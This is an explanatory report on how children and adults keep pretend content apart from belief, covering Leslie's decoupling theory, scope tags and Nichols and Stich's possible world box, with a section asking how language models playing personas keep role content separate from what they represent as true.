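# How humans and language models keep pretend content apart from belief

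## What is pretense, and why might pretend content need to be kept apart from belief?

Pretense is acting as if something were true while believing that it is not. A child who holds a banana to one ear and says hello to Daddy is pretending that the banana is a telephone. When the game ends, the child does not believe that bananas are telephones. Since the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers have tried to explain how the mind keeps pretense apart from belief. More recently, researchers have begun to ask a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can play a character with false opinions and still answer a direct question correctly.

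The modern form of the puzzle comes from the psychologist Leslie (1987), who thought in *Pretense and Representation* that pretending was a strange ability to find in a young animal. A mind is useful insofar as it gets things right, yet a toddler who is still learning what cups and telephones are will distort that knowledge on purpose, for fun. According to *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011), many children show what looks like make-believe by 15 months, and most can join fully in explicit games of it by 24 to 28 months.

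A pretend tea party shows how much real knowledge goes into such a game. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, tested ten children between 26 and 36 months old. Each child helped to "fill" two toy cups with imaginary juice or tea. The experimenter then turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. All ten children chose correctly, although both cups had been empty throughout. (Guessing would produce that result about once in a thousand tries.)

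Nobody had told the children that the shaken cup was now empty, but they worked it out from what they knew about real cups and liquids. Adults do the same. For *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich filmed college students acting out small scenes. One student, playing a cashier, charged $4.85 for an order, took a play-money twenty and handed back $15.15. So pretenders cannot completely separate pretend content, which is whatever holds within a game, story or role, from what they believe. They need their real knowledge and ordinary reasoning to work out what happens in the game. The problem is pretend content passing the other way, into beliefs about the real world. A child who has "spilled" the tea should treat the table as wet within the game but should not look for a real cloth to save the carpet.

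### What separation protects

The simplest danger is that pretend content would contradict what the players already believe. Each player at the tea party believes that the cup in front of them is empty. If they treated the thought that the cup is full of tea like any other belief, they would believe both. Stich and Tarzia (2015) point out in *The pretense debate* that this would presumably be bad for the game and for the players.

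Leslie worried that pretending could gradually distort a child's ideas. A child who pretends that a shell is a cup applies the idea of a cup to a shell. If the child's mind treated that use like any other, the idea of a cup would expand to include shells and, after enough games, almost anything. The child would even lose the ability to pretend that a shell is a cup, because they would already believe it was one.

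Watching other people pretend can also mislead a child. Toddlers learn what telephones are partly by watching adults talk into them. A toddler who saw her mother talk into a banana and treated this as the same kind of evidence would form a false belief about bananas or about her mother. Leslie concluded that the mind must mark off pretend content from the start, and he proposed a mechanism, decoupling, which copies a representation and suspends the copy's normal links to the world.

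Leslie called this marking off quarantine. In this report, quarantine means that the pretender neither believes pretend content nor acts on it outside the pretense. Leakage is any failure of quarantine, where pretend content affects belief, feeling or action outside the pretense. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler drew a similar contrast between quarantining and "contagion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) illustrates quarantining with someone who imagines winning the lottery but does not expect to find a million dollars at the cash machine, and contagion with someone who imagines a monster in the closet and may then hesitate to open the door.

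The person who hesitates at the closet need not believe in the monster, because pretend content can leak into feelings and behaviour without changing belief. Nichols and Stich cite an example from a database of children's conversation. Val, aged four, suggests pretending that a monster is coming, and Abe, also four, refuses because it would be too scary. Abe seems to know that the monster would be made up, but he expects to be frightened anyway.

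A pretender can remember the game and have true beliefs about it without breaking quarantine. After the tea party, a child can correctly remember that the players pretended one cup was "full". Nichols and Stich also point out that quarantine has to hold both during the game, while the child is talking into the banana, and afterwards, so that the child does not remember a real conversation with Daddy. They informally asked ten of their students whether, while pretending, they had ever thought even for a moment that they were really in a restaurant, and all ten said no. This was not a stringent test, but few would expect a different answer.

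### Pretense, error, lying and supposition

Acting on a false belief can look like pretense from outside. Leslie gives the example of a person who jumps up because they think they see a spider on the table. They act as if a spider were there, but they are just wrong. Someone who is pretending also perceives the real situation correctly, which an earlier researcher had called "double knowledge". A toddler who mistakes a lump of wood for soap isn't pretending either. Neither the toddler nor the person who jumps up has pretend content to keep apart from belief, because they already believe the false content.

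People can pretend something that they also believe. At the tea party, the child pretends that the shaken cup is empty and knows that it really is empty. Pretending that something is so therefore can't be defined as acting as if it were so while believing that it is not. Langland-Hassan, in *What it is to pretend*, applies the disbelief requirement to the whole episode, so a pretender can believe some of what they pretend but must disbelieve at least one part of it. Doubt is not enough. A driver who feeds a parking meter on a Sunday, unsure whether the rules require it, is being careful. A driver who feeds it while certain that parking is free is more likely to be pretending, perhaps for a film, to fool someone, or in a game with a child.

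Pretense also depends on intention. A footballer who limps home after a match moves much like a pirate with a wooden leg, but is pretending only if the limp is meant to imitate the pirate's. In Langland-Hassan's later formulation, a pretense begins when someone tries to make one thing like another while believing that it is not that other thing. This covers the child who flies a pencil through the air as a rocket. Definitions in terms of "acting as if" have trouble with this case because nobody would behave as the child does if the pencil really were a rocket.

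Pretending differs from lying, though the two overlap. In 1958, the philosopher J. L. Austin defined pretending as involving an intent to deceive. Langland-Hassan objects that this rules out a child playing alone in the garden, and that a film has not failed if its audience leaves without any false beliefs. A thief who dresses as a security guard to rob a bank is pretending in order to deceive, but a three-year-old who crawls about meowing is not, and she isn't disappointed when everyone still believes she is a girl. Pretending becomes lying when the pretender tries to make someone else believe the pretend content. Quarantine concerns the pretender's own beliefs, and the thief needs it as much as the three-year-old does, because a thief who came to believe he was a guard would no longer try to rob the bank.

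People can also suppose or imagine something without playing at it. In *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, Lillard (2001) distinguishes imagining from pretending by projection. To imagine a boat is only to have the idea of one, while to pretend that a box is a boat is to lay that idea over the box, deliberately and knowingly. Langland-Hassan thinks that pretending must show in behaviour, but Lillard disagrees. Lillard describes a child who has left the "boat" at the "shore" and is pretending to sleep some distance away. The child is doing nothing to the box, yet will protest if somebody takes it. Liao and Gendler note that how closely pretense and imagination are tied is partly a matter of terminology, and they reserve "pretense" for the behaviour and "imagination" for the state of mind. This matters little for quarantine, since a mathematician who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that there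 is a largest prime number also has to reason from the supposition without ending up believing it.

### Belief, and what a "box" is

Philosophers distinguish belief from imagination in two ways. The first is by their effect on action. A man will reach for water if he believes his trousers are on fire, but not if he only imagines it. The second is by whether falsity counts as a mistake, as it does for a belief but not for an imagining. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that the standard of truth is neither necessary nor sufficient to distinguish the two, and a long dispute over whether imagination can directly drive action in games of pretend. Here, belief means a state that guides action and responds to evidence. The child's real view of the banana qualifies because it came from looking at the banana and will guide what the child does when hungry.

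Nichols and Stich draw the mind as a diagram of boxes, and much of the later literature uses their diagram. Believing that the cup is empty means having a representation with that content in the "belief box", and wanting the cup to be empty means having a representation with the same content in the "desire box". Each box groups states that share a causal role, meaning what typically produces them and what they typically produce. Nichols and Stich explicitly warn that the states in one box need not be located together in the brain. A theorist who proposes a separate box for pretend content is therefore claiming that pretend content behaves differently from belief in some regular way. Evidence that people act on pretend content just as they act on belief would refute this claim, but a brain scan that found no special region for pretending would not.

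### The same puzzle in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by repeating that step. The computation depends on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The text the model receives in use is called the prompt, and it includes a user's question, the conversation so far, and often instructions from whoever runs the service. As the model processes a prompt, it computes further numbers, called activations, that are specific to that text. It computes them in a series of layers, each of which reads from a running list of numbers and updates it. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so a new prompt changes only the activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further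 training, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples.

A persona is a character that a model writes or speaks as. It can be a historical figure, a villain in a story, or the polite assistant that answers by default. A single line in the prompt can be enough to make a model adopt a persona, and fine-tuning can instill one more durably.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, start from the observation that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and, when it plays Aristotle, assert that the Sun orbits the Earth. This has the same structure as the tea party. To play Aristotle convincingly, the model needs a lot of accurate information about him and has to draw conclusions that fit an Earth-centred universe, including ones that the prompt never mentioned. Yet a user who drops the game and asks for help with astronomy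 homework should get the modern answer. Without a quarantine, the role might change what the model represents as true. A model that has one should differ in some way in how it handles the claims it makes as Aristotle and those it makes as fact.

The comparison between humans and language models is limited because, by Langland-Hassan's definition, a pretender intends something and disbelieves something, and we cannot simply assume that a language model does either. The idea of pretend content is easier to apply to models, because the game or role fixes that content regardless of what happens inside the player. The word "belief" needs more care. Sturgeon and colleagues use it as shorthand for how a model's activations register a claim, how firmly the model defends the claim under challenge, and whether it reasons from the claim. They do not suggest that the model literally holds beliefs.

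One question about quarantine in models is whether a model keeps pretend content apart from belief within a single text. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models short passages in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. To answer a question about the cup, a model has to track the frame, the context in which each claim holds. Prompting a model to play Aristotle raises the same issue on a larger scale. In both cases, any separation has to be made in the activations, and the weights do not change. A new conversation carries over nothing from the old one unless someone includes the earlier text.

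The other question is whether a model keeps pretend content apart from belief after being trained on it. Training on fiction or falsehood adjusts the model's weights, so the effects can appear in any later conversation, including ones that involve no pretense. The model is then more like the toddler who learns about telephones from a mother with a banana, and there is reason to think it can learn the wrong thing. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning gave models false beliefs that behaved much like genuine knowledge, although beliefs that clashed with basic facts about the world remained brittle. Even a model that never confuses a story's green cup with real cups while reading might become more inclined to say that cups are green after fine-tuning on a thousand such stories.

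## How does Leslie's theory of decoupling work?

In his 1987 paper, Leslie assumed that infants can form primary representations from the start, before they begin to pretend. These describe the world as accurately as the infant can manage, and they are useful to the infant because they are literal. Seeing a cup produces one, and the stored fact that cups hold liquid is another.

Pretending seems to need two representations at once, one of the real situation and one of the pretend situation. Earlier theorists thought of it in roughly this way. Jean Piaget, for example, wrote about a girl who pretended that her mother's hair was a cat, and described this as a "symbolic identification" of the hair with a cat. Leslie objected that if both representations are primary, they make contradictory literal claims about the same object. He called the resulting damage representational abuse.

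Without decoupling, a child who pretends that a shell is a cup would end up counting the shell as a cup, and a child who pretends that a red car is yellow would stretch the idea of yellow to cover red things. Pretending that an empty cup contains water would be worse, because the thought contradicts itself. If the child accepted it, the child could no longer reason from "the cup is empty" to "there is nothing in it". An imaginary spoon poses a different problem, because the room contains nothing for the idea of a spoon to refer to.

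### Three forms of pretense

Leslie counts play as pretense only if the child substitutes one object for another, gives something a pretend property, or imagines an object that isn't there. Under this narrow definition, a toddler who pushes a toy car along the floor and says "brrrm" may not count as pretending, because she may only be showing how people normally use toy cars.

Each form of pretense, Leslie noticed, matches an odd logical property of sentences with verbs like "believe" and "want".

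| Form of pretense | Example | What the matching sentence leaves open | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object substitution | This banana is a telephone | Reference | "Sarah-Jane believes that the prime minister lives at No. 10" |
| Pretend property | The doll's clean face is dirty | Truth | "John believes that the cat is white" |
| Imaginary object | There is a spoon here | Existence | "Jacqueline believes that the king of France is bald" |

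We can't infer the cat's colour from John's belief about it, and Jacqueline can have a belief about the king of France although France has no king. Belief also affects reference, though less obviously. In 1987 the prime minister was Margaret Thatcher, so anything true of the prime minister was true of Mrs Thatcher. Yet Sarah-Jane could believe that the prime minister lived at No. 10 without believing that Mrs Thatcher did, perhaps because she didn't know who the prime minister was. Philosophers call this opacity. Something similar happens in the banana game, where the idea of a telephone stops referring to telephones and is applied to a banana.

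Leslie thought the match between the forms of pretence and the logical properties of mental state reports was too close to be a coincidence. He proposed that pretending and understanding mental states both depend on metarepresentation, or representing a representation. The match is a good reason to think that pretend content needs its usual links to reference, truth and existence suspended. It is weaker evidence that this suspension is specific to representing minds, because sentences that don't report anyone's mental state can show the same properties. For example, "In the novel, the king of France is bald" leaves open whether France has a king.

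### The decoupler, step by step

The mechanism that Leslie proposed is called the decoupler. Suppose that a child sees an empty cup and pretends that it contains tea.

1. The child perceives the cup and forms a primary representation of it as empty.
2. A process called the expression raiser copies this representation and puts the copy inside what Leslie writes as quotation marks. The original stays where it was and keeps its normal effects, so the child still knows that the cup is empty.
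3. The manipulator alters the copy. It adds the stored knowledge that cups can hold tea, and it adds who is pretending. The result is: I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea".
4. The interpreter ties the quoted content to the cup in front of the child, which Leslie calls anchoring. The child can now pick up that cup and "drink".

The quotation marks work much as they do in print, where a reporter can write that John said "the king of France is bald" without claiming that France has a king. Likewise, a child's mind can contain "this banana is a telephone" in quotation marks without changing what the child thinks bananas are. If the child mistook the banana for a telephone, the child would have a false primary representation, without quotation marks.

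Leslie writes the finished structure as a relation with three terms, PRETEND(*a*, "*e*₁", *e*₂), where *a* is an agent, "*e*₁" is the decoupled content and *e*₂ is a primary representation of something real. When a child watches her mother talk into a banana, *a* is the mother, "*e*₁" is "it is a telephone" and *e*₂ represents the banana, so the whole relation means that the mother pretends of the banana that it is a telephone. The child has to work this out from what her mother does, and mothers usually help by exaggerating their gestures or saying what the banana is supposed to be. The child's own pretending has the same structure, with "I" as the agent.

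Pretenders also need to draw conclusions, and Leslie proposed that they use their ordinary rules for this rather than a second set. The rule that an upturned container spills its contents, for example, applies to pretend tea as well. He added the condition that if a rule's input is decoupled, its output must be decoupled too. A child who upturns the cup therefore concludes "the table is wet", where the quotation marks show that the conclusion is decoupled. The act of turning the cup over is real and is not decoupled. Much of the quarantine depends on the condition on outputs, because without it a rule could take in pretend tea and produce a real belief that the table is wet. Copying the original representation would then not have kept the pretense separate from belief.

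The interpreter can also pass the whole structure to memory, with the pretend content still in quotation marks. A child who pretended yesterday that teddy was ill can then recall "teddy is ill" today as something pretended, and continue the game from there.

Leslie's experiment with ten toddlers, which included the two "full" cups, also tested longer chains of pretend events. The experimenter took off a toy lamb's imaginary clothes, put them in a "pile" on the table and washed the lamb in a bath made of four toy bricks. When he scooped an empty cup through the bath and asked what was in it, nine of the ten children said water. He then asked nine of the children to dress the lamb again, and all nine reached or pointed to the spot where he had left the clothes. The children were keeping track of imaginary objects and reasoning about them correctly. But these results don't favor the decoupler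 over other explanations, because any theory that allows ordinary reasoning within pretend play would predict the same answers.

### What changed in 1994 and 2002

In 1994, Leslie made the decoupler part of a larger system, the theory of mind mechanism (ToMM). He took this to be innate and specialised for explaining what people do by what they think and want. By then he also called his metarepresentation the "M-representation", because the psychologist Josef Perner used "metarepresentation" to mean something more demanding. An M-representation has four parts: an agent, an attitude such as pretending or believing, an anchor, and a description of the imagined situation.

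In the 1994 paper, Leslie explains decoupling less by copying and more by its effect on inference. "The empty cup is full" is a contradiction. "I pretend that the empty cup is full" is not, but "I pretend that the cup is both empty and full" is, so adding "pretend" does not remove contradictions in general. Leslie proposes that decoupling adds a level to the representation, and that the mind checks for contradictions within each level but not between them. In the second sentence, the cup is empty on the upper level and full on the lower one, so there is no contradiction. In the third, it is both empty and full on the lower level, so there is one. This also explains how a child can pretend that an empty cup is empty and then "refill" it, since the real and pretend emptiness are on different levels.

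Leslie (2002), in *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, argues that children in fact pretend by using the concept PRETEND (he puts concepts in capitals), and have no separate mode of processing for it. Believing, by contrast, is processing a representation in a certain way, which a one-year-old or a monkey can do without any idea of what a belief is. Pretending could have worked the same way if humans had a special pretend mode and acquired the concept of pretending only later.

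Leslie's main evidence is that children start to pretend at about the same age as they start to understand pretending in others, as we should expect if they use one concept for both. He put both abilities at around 22 to 24 months, but *How Do Children Represent Pretend Play?* (Friedman, 2013) cites later studies in which children recognised pretense at 15 or 16 months. Children of that age also do things that look like make-believe, so the two abilities may still appear at the same age, though the dates are too approximate to rule out a gap of some months.

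Leslie also argued that a person needs the concept of pretending in order to pretend, because people pretend on purpose and know that they are doing it, whereas beliefs just happen to them. To act deliberately, a person must represent the goal of the act, and the goal of pretending that a cup is full is to pretend that it is full. This conclusion is open to question, because a child's goal might only be to behave as if the cup were full. Nichols and Stich describe pretending in roughly this way, and Friedman and Leslie (2007) reject that account.

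Decoupling has a smaller role in the 2002 version. Leslie still thought that pretending requires decoupling, but he added that understanding false beliefs requires it too, and that hypothetical reasoning probably does as well. He also thought that decoupling alone would not make a child pretend.

### Scope tags

In *Consider the Source* (2000), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extend the idea of decoupling well beyond pretense. They argue that people depend unusually heavily on information that is true only in some places, at some times or according to some people. A !Kung hunter in southern Africa, for example, has to know which beetle larvae will poison an arrow, where they live, and which animals the poison kills. Applying such information where it doesn't hold can do harm, and reasoning from it spreads the error, just as one wrong entry in a running total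 makes every later total wrong.

Their solution is to attach tags to pieces of information that limit which inferences may use them. "There are beetles suitable for arrow poison" might be tagged "at Nyae Nyae", and "The nuts are ripe" might be tagged "in autumn". A claim made by someone else is tagged with that person's name. The hunter can reason freely with a tagged fact within its scope but can't remove the tag and use the fact anywhere.

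Information with no tag, not even one marking it as true, can combine with anything else in the mind. Cosmides and Tooby call this "architectural truth". They think that the earliest animal minds had only untagged information, and that information in ours is still untagged by default. Leslie's primary representations would be untagged. His M-representation becomes one of many kinds of tagged representation, and its agent slot is a kind of source tag. Cosmides and Tooby would add a tag for time, since "Nike believes it" and "Nike used to believe it" describe different states of mind.

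Tags can also allow information to leave quarantine. A hunter wants to catch a monkey that could escape along a branch. He imagines breaking the branch and concludes that the monkey would be trapped. While the real branch is intact, that conclusion must stay inside the supposition. Once he has broken the branch, he should believe the conclusion and start climbing. A mind that permanently sealed off every supposition would be useless for planning, so quarantine has to include some test for when content may leave. Pretend content usually fails that test, although a child who pretends to be hungry may later become hungry.

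This account also suggests how quarantine could fail. Keeping tags takes effort, and Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to drop them once a fact seems well enough established. For example, most people know that plants photosynthesise but not who told them. If someone kept the content of a story but lost the tag marking it as a story, the content would become an ordinary belief by default.

The direct evidence for tags is weaker than the argument that they are needed. Cosmides and Tooby cite an experiment by Gerrig and Prentice in which people read a story containing claims such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious". The readers then judged whether statements were true in the real world, and were faster for statements that conflicted with their knowledge than for those that fitted it. Cosmides and Tooby infer that readers store the conflicting claims separately. The difference in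 speed supports this only indirectly, since people might quickly reject such striking false claims wherever they store them.

Scope tags also make Leslie's theory harder to defend in one respect. If a tag such as "at Nyae Nyae" can restrict a fact about beetles, a tag meaning "in the game" might restrict a pretend claim about tea without the child having to think about anyone's mind. Leslie accepts, citing Cosmides and Tooby, that decoupling is not unique to pretense. He therefore needs separate evidence that pretenders use a mental-state concept.

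### Do children understand pretending as a mental state?

Some of the evidence for Leslie's theory comes from autism. In his 1987 paper, Leslie reasoned that if pretending and understanding beliefs share a mechanism, damage to it should impair both. Many studies had found that autistic children pretend much less than other children of the same mental age. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave three groups of children a false-belief test, in which a character hides something and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. About 85% of typical four-year-olds passed, as did 86% of children with Down's syndrome. Only 20% of the autistic children passed, although their average age was 12 and their average IQ was higher than that of the Down's group. The two difficulties do seem to go together, as Leslie predicted, but that could have other causes. The studies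 of pretending also measured how much children pretend, not whether pretend content leaks into what they believe.

Perner doubted that toddlers understand pretending as a mental state. In his account, a toddler can hold several models of the world, including one of the real situation and one of the pretend situation, and sees a pretender as someone who acts as if the pretend model were true. He thought children begin to understand that people have representations, which may be wrong, at about four, when they start to pass false-belief tests. Perner and two colleagues proposed in 1994 that younger children have a single concept, which they named "prelief", that covers both believing and pretending. A child with this concept understands that someone is acting on an idea that may not match reality, but does not yet distinguish a person who believes the idea from one who is playing. Rakoczy,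 Tomasello and Striano (2004) describe the supporting experiment, in which a person wrongly believed that a rabbit was in a cage and acted on that belief. Three-year-olds tended to say that this person was "pretending".

Leslie had already objected to the idea of models. Perner had said only that the pretender and the pretend situation are "associated", but a child who understands pretense has to connect them in the right way. Can-openers are associated with kitchens, yet no child thinks that can-openers pretend anything about kitchens. Leslie also pointed out that people with a false belief act as if it were true, just as pretenders act as if the pretend situation were real. He argued that if we say two-year-olds understand pretending only as acting "as if", we should be equally ready to say that four-year-olds understand false belief the same way.

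The rabbit experiment is still awkward for Leslie's view that PRETEND and BELIEVE are separate concepts from early on. The three-year-olds may only have been unsure how to use the word "pretend". Either way, they were describing another person, and a child can be confused about whether someone else is pretending or mistaken while still knowing that her own cup is empty.

The best-known experiments against Leslie's position use a troll doll called Moe. In *Young children's conceptualization of pretense*, Lillard (1993) tested four- and five-year-olds. In one version, Moe hops like a kangaroo but does not know what a kangaroo is. Adults see that he can't be pretending to be one. The children often said that he was, even though they agreed that he knew nothing about kangaroos and wasn't thinking about being one. Lillard concluded that children of this age judge whether someone is pretending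 by their physical actions.

A sorting task supports the same conclusion. In *Lion Kings or puppies*, Lillard and Sobel (1999) asked 24 children, aged from four years and one month to five years and seven months, to sort cards into boxes for things that need only a mind, only a body, or both. All 24 had sorted control cards such as "think about a cat" and "get wet in the rain" almost perfectly. But they chose a box that included the mind only 43% of the time for cards about pretending to be something ordinary, like a puppy, and 58% of the time for fantasy characters such as Batman. The children evidently had some idea that pretending involves the mind, but they applied it unevenly.

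Friedman defends Leslie on this point, replying that these experiments test the wrong thing. A child can have the concept of pretending without knowing everything that pretending requires. When children say that Moe is pretending to be a kangaroo, they are wrong about Moe, but they may still be using the concept PRETEND. Friedman cites a 2001 study in which German and Leslie showed children aged four to six a bag that hopped because it had a rabbit inside. A troll saw the bag but not the rabbit, and did not know that rabbits existed. Many children said that the troll thought there was a rabbit in the bag. Many of these children passed an ordinary false-belief test, so they did have a concept of belief. They failed to see that nobody can have beliefs about rabbits without knowing what rabbits are, and the same difficulty would explain children's answers about Moe.

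This is a good reply to the Moe experiments, but it fits some of Lillard's other results less well. In *Children's Understanding of the Animacy Constraint on Pretense*, Lillard, Zeljo and colleagues (2000) found that three-year-olds sometimes said that lifeless objects were pretending. Even four-year-olds did so when they saw the actual objects, especially if an adult pointed out that an object looked like something else. The children did not tend to say that the objects could think. This looks more like a loose idea of what pretending is, in which resembling something is sometimes enough, than a gap in what they know about pretending.

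By then, Leslie doubted that two-year-olds know that pretending is a mental state. He held only that they have a concept that in fact refers to one. Friedman and Leslie likewise say that children can represent pretending as such without having the general concept of a mental state. Most of what children say about pretending therefore doesn't count against the theory. This also makes the theory harder to test, since even quite confused answers about trolls would be compatible with it.

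Friedman goes further and doubts that pretending is a mental state. Someone can believe or want something without acting on it, but pretending requires action. A man quietly reading a book may be imagining that a cup contains juice, but he is not pretending that it does. Saying and writing relate a person to a content, as pretending does, and they are not mental states. Friedman suggests that children see pretending as a way of communicating, much like drawing, in which actions and objects stand for other things. On this view, a child still represents who is pretending, what they are pretending and which object the pretense is about. Leslie's decoupled structure could therefore keep pretend content out of belief even if he was wrong that children understand pretending as a mental state.

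## How does the possible world box separate pretense from belief?

Nichols and Stich agree with Leslie that the mind has to mark off pretend content from belief, and they credit him with the idea. But they reject his claim that every pretender has a thought about pretending. In their theory, pretend content goes into a third box, the possible world box, alongside the belief box and the desire box.

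They began by collecting real episodes of play, because they worried that invented examples would miss something. From these they drew five features that a theory of pretense should explain:

- **A premise.** A game starts from an assumption, such as "we are having a tea party". A player has to think of it, or work out what someone else has in mind, and then decide whether to go along with it.
- **Inference.** Players work out what follows from the premise, as the student cashier did when he counted out the change.
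- **Embellishment.** Players also add things that don't follow from anything. One student, playing a diner, said that she was allergic to pepper and admitted afterwards that she had made this up. Another, playing a waiter, brought a customer a two-handed sword for his lamb chops and then accidentally beheaded the customer's companion with it.
- **Action.** A three-year-old boy on a climbing frame announced that he was a pussycat, then lay down on the ground and said that he was a dead one. A theory should explain how he knew what to do, and why he did anything at all.
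- **Quarantine.** Players keep pretend events out of their beliefs but remember them well. Gopnik and Slaughter found in 1991 that three- and four-year-olds made almost no mistakes in recalling what they had pretended. Most of the three-year-olds could not report a false belief that they themselves had held earlier.

### The parts of the theory

Nichols and Stich start from a familiar picture of the mind in which perception and inference produce beliefs, the body's needs produce some desires, and a decision system uses beliefs and desires to choose what to do. They add the following parts.

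**The possible world box** holds a description of how the world would be if some assumption were true. The person need not believe the assumption or want it to be true. The box is a temporary workspace. Nichols and Stich suspect that it evolved for planning, hypothetical reasoning or understanding other people, and that pretend play made use of it later. Their 2003 book *Mindreading* made the box part of a larger account of how people understand other minds. The name is slightly misleading, because the box can also hold descriptions of impossible situations, such as one in which there is a largest prime number. A game of pretend begins when a player puts its premise into the box.

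People reason about a pretense with the same inference mechanism they use to reason about the real world. Hardly anything follows from the premise "this is a telephone" unless the player also knows what telephones are for and how people hold them, and that knowledge is in the belief box. Nichols and Stich therefore suppose that the player's beliefs are also available in the possible world box.

**The UpDater** prevents contradictions in the possible world box. A child at the tea party believes that the cup is empty, which contradicts the premise that the cup is full. Nichols and Stich point out that people face the same problem whenever they learn something new. Nichols believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, and then he hears the bear hit the floor, followed by giggling. He drops a few beliefs and keeps the rest. Some mechanism in the mind must make these changes,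 and Nichols and Stich call it the UpDater. In pretense, the UpDater treats the premise as if it were news and removes or alters whatever conflicts with it, but only in the possible world box, so the child's original beliefs don't change.

**The Script Elaborator** supplies the details that inference does not. People know scripts for familiar events, such as ordering, paying and then eating in a fast food restaurant. When one student opened a game with "Welcome to Wendy's", her customer's knowledge of the menu ruled out tacos and hot dogs. The customer still had to choose from the menu, and she ordered a small hamburger with ketchup, jumbo fries and a large sweet tea. Players can also ignore the script, as the waiter with the sword did. Nichols and Stich admit that they have no detailed account of how people make such choices, so "Script Elaborator" is mostly a label for whatever mechanism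 makes them.

All of this could happen in someone who is sitting still and imagining a tea party. To explain why pretenders act, Nichols and Stich add **a real desire** to behave much like someone or something in the possible world box. The player also needs to know what that behaviour would be, so they propose that the contents of the box give rise to conditional beliefs, such as "if we were having a tea party, this cup would be full". This conditional can be true even though the cup is empty, so it can enter the belief box without adding a false belief. In this theory, pretend content affects action only through such conditional beliefs.

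Other theorists had suggested that pretenders have imaginary desires as well as imaginary beliefs. Nichols and Stich object that people can easily pretend to be a train or a dead cat, neither of which wants anything. They also argue that a child with an imaginary desire for pie and an imaginary belief that a lump of mud is a pie should eat the mud. In their theory, the child wants to do roughly what a pie-eater would do but also wants not to eat mud, so the child stops short of eating it. Similarly, a student pretending to have a burglar in the basement reached for a real telephone and touched the buttons for 9-1-1 without pressing them.

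### The tea party, box by box

Suppose the toy cups in Leslie's experiment are blue and green, and the experimenter turns over the green one. Nichols and Stich don't list every representation involved, but on their theory the two boxes would contain roughly the following.

| Moment | Belief box | Possible world box |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. | Nothing |
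| After the players "fill" the cups | Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. | We are having a tea party. The blue cup is full. The green cup is full. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. |
| After the experimenter turns the green cup over | Both cups are empty. He turned the green cup over. | The blue cup is full. He turned the green cup over. The green cup is empty. |
| After the game | Both cups are empty. We pretended that the blue cup was full. | Nothing that the child still needs |

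When the players pretend to fill the cups, the UpDater keeps "both cups are empty" out of the possible world box but lets in the fact about upturned cups, because nothing about a tea party conflicts with it. The child then sees the experimenter actually turn the green cup over, so this event goes into both boxes. In the possible world box, it combines with the claim that the green cup is full and the fact about upturned cups. The inference mechanism derives the claim that the green cup is now empty, and the UpDater deletes the claim that it is full. The child then believes that if this were a real tea party, the green cup would be the empty one, and points to it to keep playing.

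The 2000 version explains little about how the box is updated during a game. Stich and Tarzia later adopted an amendment by Weinberg and Meskin, who distinguish a single input, such as the opening premise, from a continuous stream of inputs. A continuous stream can update an observer's box as another player acts.

After the experimenter turns the green cup over, "the green cup is empty" is in both the belief box and the possible world box. The two representations have the same content but different effects. The one in the belief box keeps a thirsty child from expecting a drink from the cup, while the one in the possible world box may lead the child to offer to refill it. Nichols and Stich conclude that content can't distinguish pretending from believing.

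When the game ends, the child has nothing to undo, because the child believed throughout that both cups were empty. An older child will also have a true belief about what the players pretended. Nichols and Stich think that a very young child could pretend without any beliefs about pretending, guided only by the conditional beliefs. They don't explain how such a child would later remember the tea party as a game.

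### One code, two roles

The theory claims that pretend content and belief share the same code and inference mechanism, and that they differ in functional, or causal, role. Researchers can test these two claims separately.

For Nichols and Stich, two sets of representations share a code if they get their meaning in the same way. "Hamlet is the Prince of Denmark", in the possible world box, then has the same logical form as the belief "Charles is the Prince of Wales", and any mechanism that works on both boxes should treat the two representations alike. Nichols and Stich suspect that the emotional systems do work on both, which would explain why Abe expected a pretend monster to frighten him. If so, we should expect pretend content to leak into feeling even when the box is working properly.

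Pretense with props is harder to describe, because "this banana is a telephone" seems to imply that some telephones are edible. Nichols and Stich interrupted several students in the middle of the banana game to ask whether they were pretending that you could sometimes eat or peel a telephone, and the students said they weren't. Nichols and Stich therefore prefer to write the pretend representation as "this is a telephone", where "this" refers to the banana without describing it as a fruit. Ordinary beliefs can have the same form, as when someone looks at a parcel and thinks "that's going to explode".

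Beliefs come largely from perception and inference and feed directly into decisions, whereas the contents of the possible world box come from a premise that somebody chose and affect decisions only through conditional beliefs. Nichols and Stich suggest that motives might also interfere with the UpDater much less when it works on a pretend scenario than when it works on beliefs. They cite an experiment by Ziva Kunda in which heavy caffeine users were much less willing than light users to believe evidence that caffeine is harmful.

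Neither claim depends on anything specific to children, so we can test both in any system that handles fiction as well as fact. If the code and the mechanism are shared, the system should draw the same conclusions from a pretend spill as from a real one and make the same kinds of mistakes. If the roles differ, it should use those conclusions differently. A system could pass only the first test, reasoning well about stories without quarantining their content from its beliefs.

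The theory describes quarantine better than it explains it. According to Nichols and Stich, people who pretend that there is a burglar in the basement don't believe it because they never put that representation in their belief box. But a box only stands for a causal role, so saying that pretend content stays in a different box only means that it doesn't behave like belief, which is what we wanted to explain. The gap is more noticeable because a single inference mechanism adds conclusions to both boxes, so something must ensure that a conclusion about pretend tea goes into the right one. Leslie at least stated a rule for this, that decoupled inputs give decoupled outputs.

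### What Nichols and Stich drop from Leslie's theory

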